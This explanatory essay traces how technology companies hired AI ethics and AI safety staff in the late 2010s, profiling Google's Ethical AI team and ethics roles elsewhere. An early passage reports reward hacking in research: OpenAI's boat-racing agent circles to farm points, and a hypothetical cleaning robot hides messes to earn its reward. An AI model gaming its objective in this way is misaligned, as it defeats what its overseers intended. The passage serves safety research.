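# How Companies Hired AI Ethics Teams and AI Safety Teams in the Late 2010s

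## The two kinds of team and where their members were said to come from

Between about 2015 and 2020, Google, its London laboratory DeepMind, the newly founded OpenAI, Microsoft and other technology companies hired people to deal with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They worked mainly in two kinds of team. An ethics team, whatever the company called it, studied fairness, accountability or the social effects of AI. A safety team did technical research to make AI systems do what people intend, covering both existing systems and the much more capable ones that might follow. Some large firms also made individual employees responsible for ethics across the company. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called these people "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying that the person responsible for a project "owns" it.

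### What the teams worked on

Many websites filter abusive comments with software that can give each sentence a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, all at Google, tested one of these tools on sentences that differ by a word or two. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39, and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. They then took 1,000 sentences from the forum Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases about disability. Phrases recommended by published guidelines raised the score by 0.007 on average, while discouraged phrases raised it by 0.057. The increase was larger for some kinds of disability, even in the recommended wording.

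A likely cause was the text such tools learn from. In a large public set of online comments, people who mentioned mental illness also wrote unusually often about guns, homelessness and drugs. A site that trusted the scores could hide harmless remarks by disabled people about their own lives. This is a typical subject for an ethics team, although the authors listed only Google as their employer and did not name a team.

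The safety example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward was the game's score, which went up when the boat hit targets along the route, not when it made progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock down the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

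*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016), had listed this kind of failure among five open problems earlier that year. The paper was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) illustrated the problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through and still collect its reward, which is the same kind of failure as the boat's. It might ask for human feedback annoyingly often, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying new ways of mopping. It might also carry habits from a factory floor into an office, where they are no longer safe. Olah called these issues minor at present but important for future systems.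 Researchers now use "alignment" for the general problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend.

In both the toxicity scores and the racing boat example, a number was a poor substitute for something people cared about. The two cases differ mostly in why the researchers were concerned. Hutchinson and colleagues worried that a tool already in use could silence people. Clark and Amodei thought the boat itself was harmless but took it as a warning about systems with more at stake.

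It is therefore hard to tell from the teams' names where one field ends. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems is safety research. The disability study would easily count. But they argue that the definition doesn't fit well with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. The labels "ethics team" and "safety team" are best used to describe what a group did, without judging whose work made anyone safer.

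### The communities outside the companies

Each kind of team had a larger research community around it. For ethics teams, this was the fairness, accountability and transparency community. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces that community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which is social research on how science and technology develop in society. Donors who raised $26 million for research on AI ethics and governance later recalled, in a Knight Foundation evaluation (2022), that the area "hadn't taken shape at all" in 2016.

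The field took shape quickly. Also in 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black people as future offenders more often than white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Large companies took an interest almost at once. Firms such as Google sponsored the field's conferences, gave out grants and hired its best-known experts, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, date from 2018. Company staff and the research community overlapped from the beginning. Solon Barocas, who co-founded FAccT, is also a member of Microsoft's ethics research group, according to his biography at Data & Society, a research institute.

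The AI safety community began with a different worry, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, might threaten humanity's existence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the community's ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both had this fear. Two movements took it up. One was effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, including through the choice of a career. The career advice group 80,000 Hours grew out of it. The other was the rationalist community, the network around the online forum LessWrong, whose members care about clear reasoning and worried about advanced AI early. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits these two movements with making AI safety popular. The ties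 were public. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, presented its machine learning agenda at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and put the talk on its website as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

This community relied less on universities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety and noted that researchers often discuss new work in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage and perhaps missing some of its strengths. This matters for hiring because a newcomer could discover the field through a forum or a careers adviser without ever attending a lecture on it.

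Some distance between the two communities was already visible in 2016. After watching that summer's White House symposia on AI, Conn (2016) remarked in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, how often researchers insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a later and stronger description by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson said he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

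*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the one large-scale attempt to measure the gap. It sorted 6,442 conference papers by their keywords, looked at who wrote with whom, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Yet just over half of the authors with two or more papers had keywords from both fields across their work, so individual researchers were less divided than the percentage suggests. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, so the split in co-authorship could be a result of how companies had hired in the 2010s, or it could be unrelated.

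### When the teams formed

OpenAI opened in December 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. By December 2016, Amodei, one of the three from Google Brain, was writing for OpenAI.

Most of the ethics teams became public in 2017. Microsoft posted a page for its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics on 20 March, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017), though the group may well be older. Google's Ethical AI team dates from the same year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. DeepMind announced a research unit called Ethics & Society on 3 October. DeepMind's year-end review, *2017* (2017), mentioned the new unit alongside an "established technical safety team",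 so safety research at DeepMind predated the ethics unit.

Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher, joined Google in September 2018 to co-lead the Ethical AI team with its founder, Margaret Mitchell. In the summer of 2019, Metcalf and colleagues described a recent spike in the money and staff that Silicon Valley companies gave to ethics. The period ends in December 2020, when Gebru left Google in a dispute over a research paper.

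The two kinds of team were also formed for different reasons. Metcalf and colleagues connect the rise of ethics owners with public scandals, including racial bias in facial recognition and the misuse of personal data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Nearly all the people they interviewed said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Olah wrote in his announcement of the safety paper that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and that he and his co-authors wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. The announcement mentions no scandal. A company under public criticism and a laboratory with a new research programme will probably look for different people, even before personal contacts affect hiring.

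### The hiring pipeline

A hiring pipeline, the sequence through which a team gets its members, has four steps. The first is training, which covers what a person studied and learned to do. The second is the network of colleagues, events and forums through which candidates and employers learn of each other. The third is advice or an invitation, such as a careers adviser recommending the field or a manager asking a researcher to apply. Gebru, for example, told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had not planned to work at Google until two of its research leaders, whom she met at a 2017 workshop for Black AI researchers, suggested it. The fourth is selection, in which the employer decides whom to hire and for what post. In AI laboratories the two main technical posts were research scientist, which usually required a PhD, and research engineer, which required strong programming skill.

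The steps are best considered separately because two people can share one and differ in the next. A new PhD in machine learning was qualified for either kind of team. If one such graduate went into ethics and another into safety, the reason may be the people they knew or the jobs a company was advertising that year, which their degrees would not show.

In the usual account, ethics teams drew on sociology, law, human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and civil-rights groups, while safety teams drew on machine learning PhDs, effective-altruist career advice and the rationalist community. This account is often combined with the claim that these origins shaped what each team studied and where its members' loyalty lay. Loyalty here means whom or what a person stands by when the employer's wishes conflict with other commitments, and it is judged by what the person did.

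The companies' own statements lend the account some support. Microsoft Research's current *FATE* page lists sociology, anthropology, media studies and law among the fields the group draws on. At DeepMind, Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, promised to bring together experts from the humanities and social sciences and voices from civil society. But neither statement shows who was hired or what degrees they held, and evidence about individual backgrounds casts some doubt on the account's starting premise about ethics teams. Most of the 17 people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed had strong technical backgrounds in computer science. Only a few held business or social science degrees, and one came from the humanities. Gebru trained as an electrical engineer before her doctoral work in computer vision.

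### The evidence on hiring

The evidence on these careers comes from press interviews, official biographies, published job advice and a few small studies, all of which are incomplete. Biographies cover training well but seldom mention who introduced someone to an employer. Job advice shows what advisers recommended, but not who followed it and got the job. The fullest press accounts of Google's hiring appeared after Gebru's departure, and that bitter end may have affected how former staff recalled their friendly first meetings.

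The interview studies have narrow samples. Metcalf and colleagues spoke to people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California, which excluded laboratories as small as OpenAI was then. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 ethics and safety researchers and interviewed 17, but about 70 per cent of those surveyed worked in universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. Their respondents averaged less than five years in the field, so most probably entered it after 2020. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who studied papers, say that the communities still need anthropological or sociological study.

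The largest gap is in staff records. No company has published a list of its ethics or safety staff by background, or of the applicants it turned down, so nobody can work out what share of a team arrived by a given route. A few well-documented careers can show that not all safety researchers came through effective altruism, for example, but not whether most did.

Guessing at people's allegiances is particularly risky. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) treat the people around AI safety as one "epistemic community" whose members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. That may be true of the network but not of a particular person in it. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into camps makes it easier to pigeonhole them, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that all safety researchers share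 one philosophy as one of the field's oversimplified stories. A report should therefore record a person's tie to a movement only where that person or an official biography states it. Shared readers or co-authors are not enough. For example, someone copied Olah's announcement to LessWrong as *Concrete problems in AI safety*, which is evidence of a forum reader's interest but not of Olah's allegiance.

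## Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team began with Margaret Mitchell, who joined the company from Microsoft in 2016. Her specialty was software that produces language. She told Google's blog in a staff profile that she taught herself to code at 13 and wrote her final thesis at Reed College on computational linguistics. She then earned a master's degree in the same field and a PhD in computer science. According to *Margaret Mitchell*, a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she also worked at a medical university in Oregon from 2005 to 2012, on language software for neurological disorders and on aids for people who cannot speak.

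At Microsoft Research, Mitchell built programs that describe pictures in words. One result was Seeing AI, an app that describes the world aloud to blind people. Simonite reports that the programs' errors began to trouble Mitchell around 2015. A system she was training described someone with pale skin as a "person" and someone with dark skin as a "Black person". It captioned a picture of a burning oil depot "great view". Mitchell came to think that AI was full of such faults and that nobody else was working on them.

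Accounts differ on why she then moved to Google. Simonite writes that she went there to work on these faults full-time. In Hugging Face's *Machine Learning Experts*, an interview with the AI start-up she joined in 2021, Mitchell said she had left Microsoft to work on big-data problems in deep learning and started focusing on fairness at Google. Bloomberg reports that ethical AI research was her first project there. Google may therefore have recruited someone who had already decided to work on ethics, or a machine learning researcher who changed her subject soon after she arrived. Either way, she fit Google's usual hiring profile, as a computer scientist with a doctorate and several years at a rival laboratory.

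Google was only starting to study fairness. A couple of weeks before Mitchell arrived, it published its first paper on the subject, about how software, such as a program that predicts loan defaults, could treat people equally regardless of race or gender. Simonite reports that managers had held the paper back for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software. Mitchell met the same caution with her first Google paper, which was about detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders. Although she had chosen smiles partly for their pleasant associations, she still had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers.

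Support came from ordinary employees, some of whom had formed their own working groups on responsible AI. In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked Mitchell, whose work they already knew, to be their manager. Bloomberg dates the Ethical AI team from that request. By the end of the year she was leading a small group and offering its help to other teams. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who joined later, told Bloomberg that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, and that Google had not been feeling "particularly magnanimous". Hanna probably heard this second-hand, but the order of events supports her. The team seems to have begun with the two employees' request rather than with a search by Google for an ethics leader.

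Mitchell had already helped create a research group called Cognition at Microsoft and co-founded a machine learning fairness group at Google, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021). In the interview, she described herself as a tech nerd who loved to code, and said she worried that people might think she wanted to stop technology. Her programming was useful to the team because Google did not regularly assign engineers to its work. When a product group wanted to add a safeguard, Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

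### Recruiting Timnit Gebru

Gebru earned her PhD in computer vision at Stanford, where she used 22 million cars in Google Street View images to estimate characteristics of American neighbourhoods, such as income and voting patterns. In the summer of 2017 she moved to Microsoft Research in New York for a postdoc in its FATE group, according to her Stanford web page, *Timnit Gebru*.

Like Mitchell, Gebru came to ethics through faults in her own technical work, without a degree in a social science. ProPublica's report on COMPAS made her wonder whether the crime data she had used reflected biased policing. Her supervisor, Fei-Fei Li, encouraged her to connect her technical work with her interest in social justice. Gebru hesitated, partly because she feared that people would see her as a Black woman first and a technologist second. But in the last chapter of her thesis, she wrote that algorithmic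 bias was one of society's most important new problems, that her own studies suffered from it, and that she planned to spend her career finding and reducing it.

An acquaintance introduced the two women by email when Gebru was about to join Microsoft, and they quickly became friends. Google's executives met Gebru through Black in AI, a group she had helped found. At the 2016 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's leading conference, she had counted six other Black people among several thousand attendees, and she already knew all of them. According to *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021), she wrote on Facebook on her first night home that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community." Black in AI grew out of an email list she had started for Black researchers.

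The group held its first workshop in December 2017, alongside NIPS in Long Beach, California. The programme mixed technical talks by Black researchers with speeches on how to make the field more welcoming, and Mitchell looked after those taking part by video. Dinner followed on the Queen Mary, an ocean liner docked in the city. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, came with Samy Bengio, another senior researcher there. Bloomberg reports that Dean used the dinner to try to recruit Gebru, one of the event's organisers, to Google. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that both men raised the idea at the workshop itself.

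Gebru had reasons to accept. She wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and Google was opening an office in Accra, Ghana, where she thought she could help. But she also had many doubts. Her Microsoft laboratory had several outspoken senior women, and friends warned her that Google's research division had a poor reputation for supporting women. Google employees were also campaigning against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Gebru signed a letter against it with more than 1,000 other researchers while still interviewing for the job.

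Google also offered Gebru a lower level than she thought her experience deserved. She raised the matter again after she started, and Google promoted her. Dean said the hiring committee had not seen her full résumé, an explanation Gebru found dubious. If he was right, Google hired a well-known researcher at too low a level because of an ordinary gap in the paperwork, even though the head of the laboratory had personally asked her to apply.

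Gebru had recently proposed "datasheets" to record what a set of training data contains, an idea she took from the component data sheets she had used as an engineer at Apple. The project raised her standing in the field, and Mitchell asked her to consider joining the Ethical AI team. Gebru considered turning Google down, but Mitchell persuaded her by proposing that they lead the team together. CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* gives a slightly different deciding factor, Mitchell's efforts to build a diverse team. The two reasons are compatible, since a co-lead would have a say in who joined next.

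Google had good reason to know that it was hiring a researcher who had just criticised her own employer's product in public. In February 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, published a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women. One of the services belonged to Microsoft, where Gebru worked, and she had given her managers little warning. She later told the Ford Foundation (2023) that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to do exactly the work she did.

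### Hiring from other disciplines

The team almost broke up within two months of Gebru's arrival in September 2018 because Mitchell was about to quit. Mitchell stayed, and by December 2020 the team had about 12 members according to Gebru, or 10 according to Metz. CNN reported that the staff included research scientists, social scientists and software engineers.

The team needed executives' permission to grow, and Dean oversaw the addition of new posts. Simonite writes that the usual recruits were computer science PhDs, and that Mitchell and Gebru had to lobby executives before they could hire sociologists and anthropologists. Bengio, who managed both women, was sympathetic. According to Gebru, 39 per cent of the people he hired were women, while colleagues complained that the research organisation as a whole had hired only 14 per cent women. Gebru also wanted to become a manager and met resistance.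 Bengio had to pass on others' question about whether she understood that a manager represents Google and can be fired. She thought that having founded a well-known nonprofit should have answered any concerns about her ability to manage.

The team hired its social scientists through an open call. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that researchers often just hire their friends, and that the team did not want to do that. Team members read all 300 applications by hand so that Google's recruiters could not filter out certain groups first. They spoke briefly to 20-odd applicants, interviewed 10 on site and hired two.

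The open call was a change from how the team's leaders had been recruited. Mitchell's first two staff were colleagues who came to her, and Gebru joined through a friend and a conversation with two executives. Few sociologists would have met the head of Google Brain at a machine learning conference, so the open call gave them a way in that personal contacts probably would not. The number of applications suggests that many people wanted such work. Simonite notes that AI ethics jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less, particularly for people without a computer science PhD.

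Hanna is the team's best-documented social scientist, and her training overlapped with the founders' more than her title suggests. She holds bachelor's degrees in sociology and in computer science and mathematics, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Alex Hanna*. Her doctorate, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was in sociology. But her dissertation was a piece of software that used machine learning and language processing to produce data on protests, according to PyData's *Alex Hanna*, a speaker's biography for a programming conference. She then became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

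Hanna had also been a labour organiser. The Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Meet 2023 Forward Award Recipient Alex Hanna MS’13, PhD’16* describes how, as a graduate student in February 2011, she helped lead a crowd into the Wisconsin governor's office, where they left 3,000 valentines on his desk to protest against a bill to limit collective bargaining by state employees. In the podcast interview *Alex Hanna on Combating AI Injustice*, from Digital Alchemy, she began the story of her career with her political work. She then practised machine learning, and turned to research on its harms after she saw how it could support existing power structures.

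Google had already hired Hanna for a job that required technical knowledge before she became a research scientist in Ethical AI. When PyData published her biography, she was working on a machine learning curriculum at Google Cloud, the company's business computing division, and was giving a tutorial on fairness. Gebru did not name the two people the team found through its open call. Hanna may have been one of them, or she may have transferred separately.

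Mark Díaz, a research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, joined the company after a PhD that combined computer science and communication, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Mark Díaz*. He had studied at Northwestern University, and Google Research's *Mark Díaz* gives his doctoral subject as age-related bias in sentiment analysis, a technique for judging whether a text is positive or negative. He could have applied to a fairness team as a computer scientist or as a social scientist, so he doesn't fit easily into the usual account of this hiring.

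Jamila Smith-Loud studied law at Howard University and held a fellowship with a journal of political and legal anthropology, according to Google Research. In Google's *Building fairness, trust and safety into machine learning*, she recalled meeting a woman from the company's public policy staff at a conference and discussing the woman's work on criminal justice. Around the same time, she read about the support Google's philanthropic arm gave to racial justice organisations. She applied for a job and joined the Trust and Safety team. She later did research on fairness across Google's products, some of it with Mitchell and Gebru. In her account, machine learning conferences and professors played no part in her joining Google.

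The team also included engineers. Dylan Baker, a software engineer, had worked at Google for four years when Baker and Hanna left in February 2022 to join Gebru's new research institute, according to Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022). Baker would therefore have joined Google around the beginning of 2018, some months before Gebru.

By late 2019 the team was looking for students with experience of archival and qualitative research, which computer science departments seldom teach. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research Intern Opportunity at Google, due Jan 15* (2019), a notice sent to students through the university's science and technology studies programme, invited master's and doctoral students with this experience to spend at least 12 weeks with the team in the summer of 2020. They were asked to send a short statement, a CV and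 the names of two referees. The notice stressed that this was a way to gauge interest and not yet a job application, so it is evidence only of the kind of students the team wanted. Hanna had earned her doctorate at the same university, though this may be a coincidence.

The team's leaders considered personal background as well as academic discipline. In 2016 Mitchell, who had worked with hundreds of men and about 10 women in five years, complained publicly that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem. She later told VentureBeat that people who had experienced discrimination better understood how things could go wrong for others, which helped the team foresee harm. Gebru also thought a mixed group would notice problems that Google's mostly white and male workforce might miss. She said that many members would not have been at Google, or perhaps even in the technology industry, without the team. Just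 after Gebru left, Deborah Raji, a fairness researcher at Mozilla, wrote a post in her defence, quoted by Fortune (2020), that called the team more diverse than any other at Google. Google has published no figures for individual teams that could confirm this.

These leaders therefore selected for personal experience of discrimination, a qualification that the usual account leaves out. A computer scientist can have it without a degree in sociology, as Gebru does.

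Other parts of Google brought in scholars in other ways. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, began as a consultant to Google Cloud in July 2018, two months before Gebru arrived. She helped set up reviews of the division's work under the company's new AI principles. In December she became a visiting researcher with Responsible Innovation, a new team in the global affairs department, according to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*. Google told Bloomberg in 2021 that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI. The Ethical AI team, with about a dozen members, was a small share of them, so its hiring may not have been typical.

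### Workshops and institutes as recruiting grounds

Google sponsored fairness events before it had an ethics team. The academic workshop FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) began in 2014. Its co-founder Moritz Hardt told Simonite that other researchers thought the subject was silly at first, because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, were unbiased. By 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school, and officials from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission attended. Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors that year.

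Most of the speakers in 2016 treated fairness as a mathematical problem and looked for definitions they could express in code. Few talked about racism or economic pressure. A company recruiting among them would probably have met people much like its existing researchers. This may help explain why Mitchell and Gebru later had to ask for permission to hire people with different backgrounds.

FAT*, the annual conference now called FAccT, grew partly out of the workshop. Google sponsored it from its first year until the organisers suspended the sponsorship in March 2021. Microsoft, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter were also sponsors by 2019.

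Google sponsored FAT/ML and FAT*, but the effect of this on its hiring is unknown. None of the published accounts of how Mitchell, Gebru and Hanna got their jobs mentions a meeting at either event. Gebru did not attend FAT/ML in 2016 or 2017, when she was still mainly building AI systems. Her connection with it was indirect, through the Microsoft group she joined in 2017, which had taken part in FAT/ML from early on. She was one of the founders of FAT* and helped to organise its 2019 conference, when she already worked for Google. The sponsorship shows that Google wanted to be present in the field, and it may have made the company more attractive to applicants.

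Gebru knew people from two New York research institutes, Data & Society and AI Now, through her postdoc. She remembered danah boyd, who founded Data & Society, and Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now, among the outspoken women at Microsoft's New York laboratory. According to Data & Society, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist from the institute who had done fieldwork in the US Air Force and in emergency healthcare, became head of responsible AI at Google Cloud, a different part of the company from Mitchell's team. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now moved in the opposite direction, leaving Google in 2019 after clashes with management over AI ethics and Project Maven. There is no sign that Mitchell, Gebru or Hanna reached the Ethical AI team through a post at either institute.

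Black in AI is the only organisation of this kind with a documented role in a hire. The workshop and dinner gave Google's executives a chance to ask Gebru to join the team, but she might have joined without those events. She already knew Mitchell by then, and Mitchell's later offer to share the leadership persuaded her. Dean had also given Black in AI money, although Bloomberg does not say whether he did so before or after the dinner.

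The same workshop had a clearer effect on Raji. In December 2017 she was a young programmer at Clarifai, a start-up whose software detected pornography in images. Her colleagues had trained it on pornography and harmless stock photographs. Most of the people in the stock photographs were white, while the pornography included more people of colour, so the program learned to flag pictures of Black people as pornographic. Raji saw few people like herself at NIPS and had begun to think AI was not for her. Then Gebru, a stranger, waved to her across the lobby and invited her to the Black in AI workshop. Raji changed her flight to stay for it and came away thinking she could work in the field. By 2020 she was publishing with Mitchell, Gebru and Smith-Loud on how companies can audit their own algorithms.

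## Ethics staff elsewhere in the technology industry

The members of Google's Ethical AI team were researchers whose job included publishing papers. Ethics owners at other companies instead had to persuade product teams across a large organisation to change how they worked, and they seldom had the power to order those changes.

### Who the ethics owners were

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people for their 2019 study of large companies with offices in California, and also did fieldwork that included meetings of ethics owners. Fifteen of the interviewees were team leaders or senior staff whose jobs covered some part of ethics, and two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody.

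Most of these ethics staff had a background in computer science, which does not fit the usual account of them. Even the few with business or social science degrees may have been computer scientists too. One woman whom the researchers describe at length had spent decades in engineering and management, and held an ethics post at a company that sells software to other businesses. She spoke fluently about justice and equity, wrote academic papers on technology ethics and gave public talks about where her industry had gone wrong. Someone who heard only those talks might have guessed that she had trained as a social scientist.

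The study's sample of seventeen people was too small to show what share of all ethics staff had technical training, and it was not random. The researchers chose people at well-known companies who held a formal ethics role or had made ethics a personal mission. The study also includes little about how each person got the job, so a computer scientist could have arrived by an internal transfer, an outside application or a friend's recommendation.

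Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, later described a broader group. At a Stanford seminar in May 2020, they spoke of interviews with people whose titles included responsible AI lead and civil liberties lead, and with heads of policy, product and legal teams. Some were engineers and others came from social science, law and the humanities, according to *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an account of the seminar by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Moss and Metcalf may have added interviews after 2019 or simply given the minority more attention. The 2019 article is clearer about proportions, so social scientists were probably present but outnumbered.

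### Research posts and product posts

Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 advertisements for responsible AI jobs from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations: data scientist, engineer, manager, director, policy analyst and two kinds of researcher. One kind of research post was for people from computer science, mathematics or engineering, and the other was for people from policy, design or the social study of technology.

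Scholars from outside the industry had their best chance with research posts, because they could show their research skill with a dissertation and published papers, as the sociologist Alex Hanna could at Google. Managers had to bring ethical practices into product development, which called for business sense and an ability to set priorities. Directors needed leadership, technical know-how and good relationships. Someone who had spent years inside a technology company could show these qualities more easily than a new PhD in sociology.

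Companies probably also favoured insiders because they thought highly of their own staff, and so had little reason to look for a philosopher or a civil-rights lawyer. Ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues about the need to "hire the best people" from top schools. The researchers saw a wider belief in the industry that people who were good at building technology would be good at other things, including ethics.

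Nobody has counted how many ethics owners moved from other jobs in the same company. Counting job advertisements would miss many of them, because a company may never advertise a new role that it gives to an existing employee.

Rismani and Moon found so few relevant vacancies on ordinary job sites that they also collected postings from referrals and mailing lists. Their sources included the mailing list of the fairness workshop FAT/ML and the website of 80,000 Hours, the effective-altruist careers group. So by the early 2020s, at least a few vacancies that looked like ethics jobs were reaching people through 80,000 Hours, which the usual account connects only with safety.

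### Two appointments at Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software to other businesses, filled one ethics post from inside and another from outside within about a year.

The insider was Kathy Baxter, who had degrees in applied psychology and engineering psychology from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to Stanford HAI's short biography, *Kathy Baxter*. Before she joined Salesforce in 2015, she had worked at Oracle, eBay and Google in user experience research, the study of how people use a product and what they need from it. This is close to human-computer interaction, one of the fields in the usual account, so her training fits that account well, although her route into ethics does not.

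Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wanted customers to be able to trust Einstein, the company's AI product. According to Salesforce, this inspired Baxter to start helping the Einstein teams look for ethical risks while she was still a user researcher. Richard Socher, the chief scientist, began including her in his conversations with Benioff when an ethical question came up. In 2018 she wrote a description of the job she wanted, using an in-house planning format that covers vision, values, methods, metrics and obstacles. She sent it to Socher, who forwarded it to Benioff. She recalled in Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019) that she had the job six days later.

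An outsider could hardly have done the same. Baxter knew the planning format, the chief scientist knew her work, and she had already advised the teams that the new post would serve. Margaret Mitchell's team at Google had started similarly, with colleagues who knew her and wanted her as their manager. Baxter also said that Benioff's stand on ethical issues had attracted her to Salesforce. But her example, his support for a San Francisco tax to fight homelessness, dates from 2018, after she had joined, so it may better explain why she stayed.

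Paula Goldman came to Salesforce from outside. In December 2018 the company announced her appointment as a vice-president and its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, leading a new office (Salesforce, 2018). Her remit was wider than Baxter's and covered the design, building and sale of all the company's software, not only AI. Baxter had started by helping teams, with no ethics title. Goldman had held her post for five years when Fortune (2024) reported on her plans for more human control over AI.

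### Turning criticism into procedures

Much of an ethics owner's work was turning complaints from outside the company into steps that employees could follow. The former engineer in the 2019 study used the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write a practical guideline for screening out problematic customers. The guideline was needed because the declaration itself gives a sales team little idea of which contracts to refuse.

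In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word* (2020), Moss and Metcalf describe ethics owners as working between a company's lawyers and its product teams. Ethics owners coordinated review boards, developed safety procedures and answered questions from the public and colleagues about the social effects of products. The people around them used "ethics" to mean moral justice, the company's values, legal risk or compliance with rules, and these meanings could conflict. For example, if a program put one racial group at a disadvantage, an ethics owner might have to deal with a data scientist who wanted to correct this by giving the group special treatment and a lawyer who said it was illegal to treat people differently by race, whatever the purpose.

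Ethics owners had no established profession to copy. Fancy (2021), in *The Ethics Owners*, lists medical research ethics, business ethics and the professional codes of engineering and computing among the available models. Some ethics owners in the 2019 study were unsure whether to report to a technical executive or to someone who dealt with matters outside the company, such as the chief legal counsel.

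Any procedure they chose had to suit managers who cared about growth and launch dates. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people would ignore a step that held them up and added no value, because nothing obliged them to take it. Another interviewee argued that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a great deal. Many of the resulting measures looked familiar to engineers, such as checklists, software that tests for bias, and "red teams", groups of staff who look for ways to misuse a product before anyone else does.

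Metcalf and colleagues worried that such measures could create an illusion of completeness. They compared this danger to NASA's situation before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. According to Diane Vaughan's history, engineers and managers developed and followed their risk procedures responsibly, but came to act as if nothing was wrong despite repeated evidence of danger. A technology company could likewise complete every item on an ethics checklist and still release a harmful product.

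Moss and Metcalf defended procedures more strongly in a 2020 essay for Data & Society. They argued that people who demand justice from technology companies are unlikely to get it unless the companies turn the demand into visible goals and make someone accountable for them. This seems right, though incomplete. The guideline on human rights could at least give critics a definite standard to hold the company to, if the company published it.

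*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf 2020) described six tensions that ethics owners had to manage because they could not resolve them. The report drew on interviews and observation, but its published summary does not give the number of interviews. Moss and Metcalf had also written the 2019 study, with a third author, so the report may share material with that study and is not independent confirmation of it.

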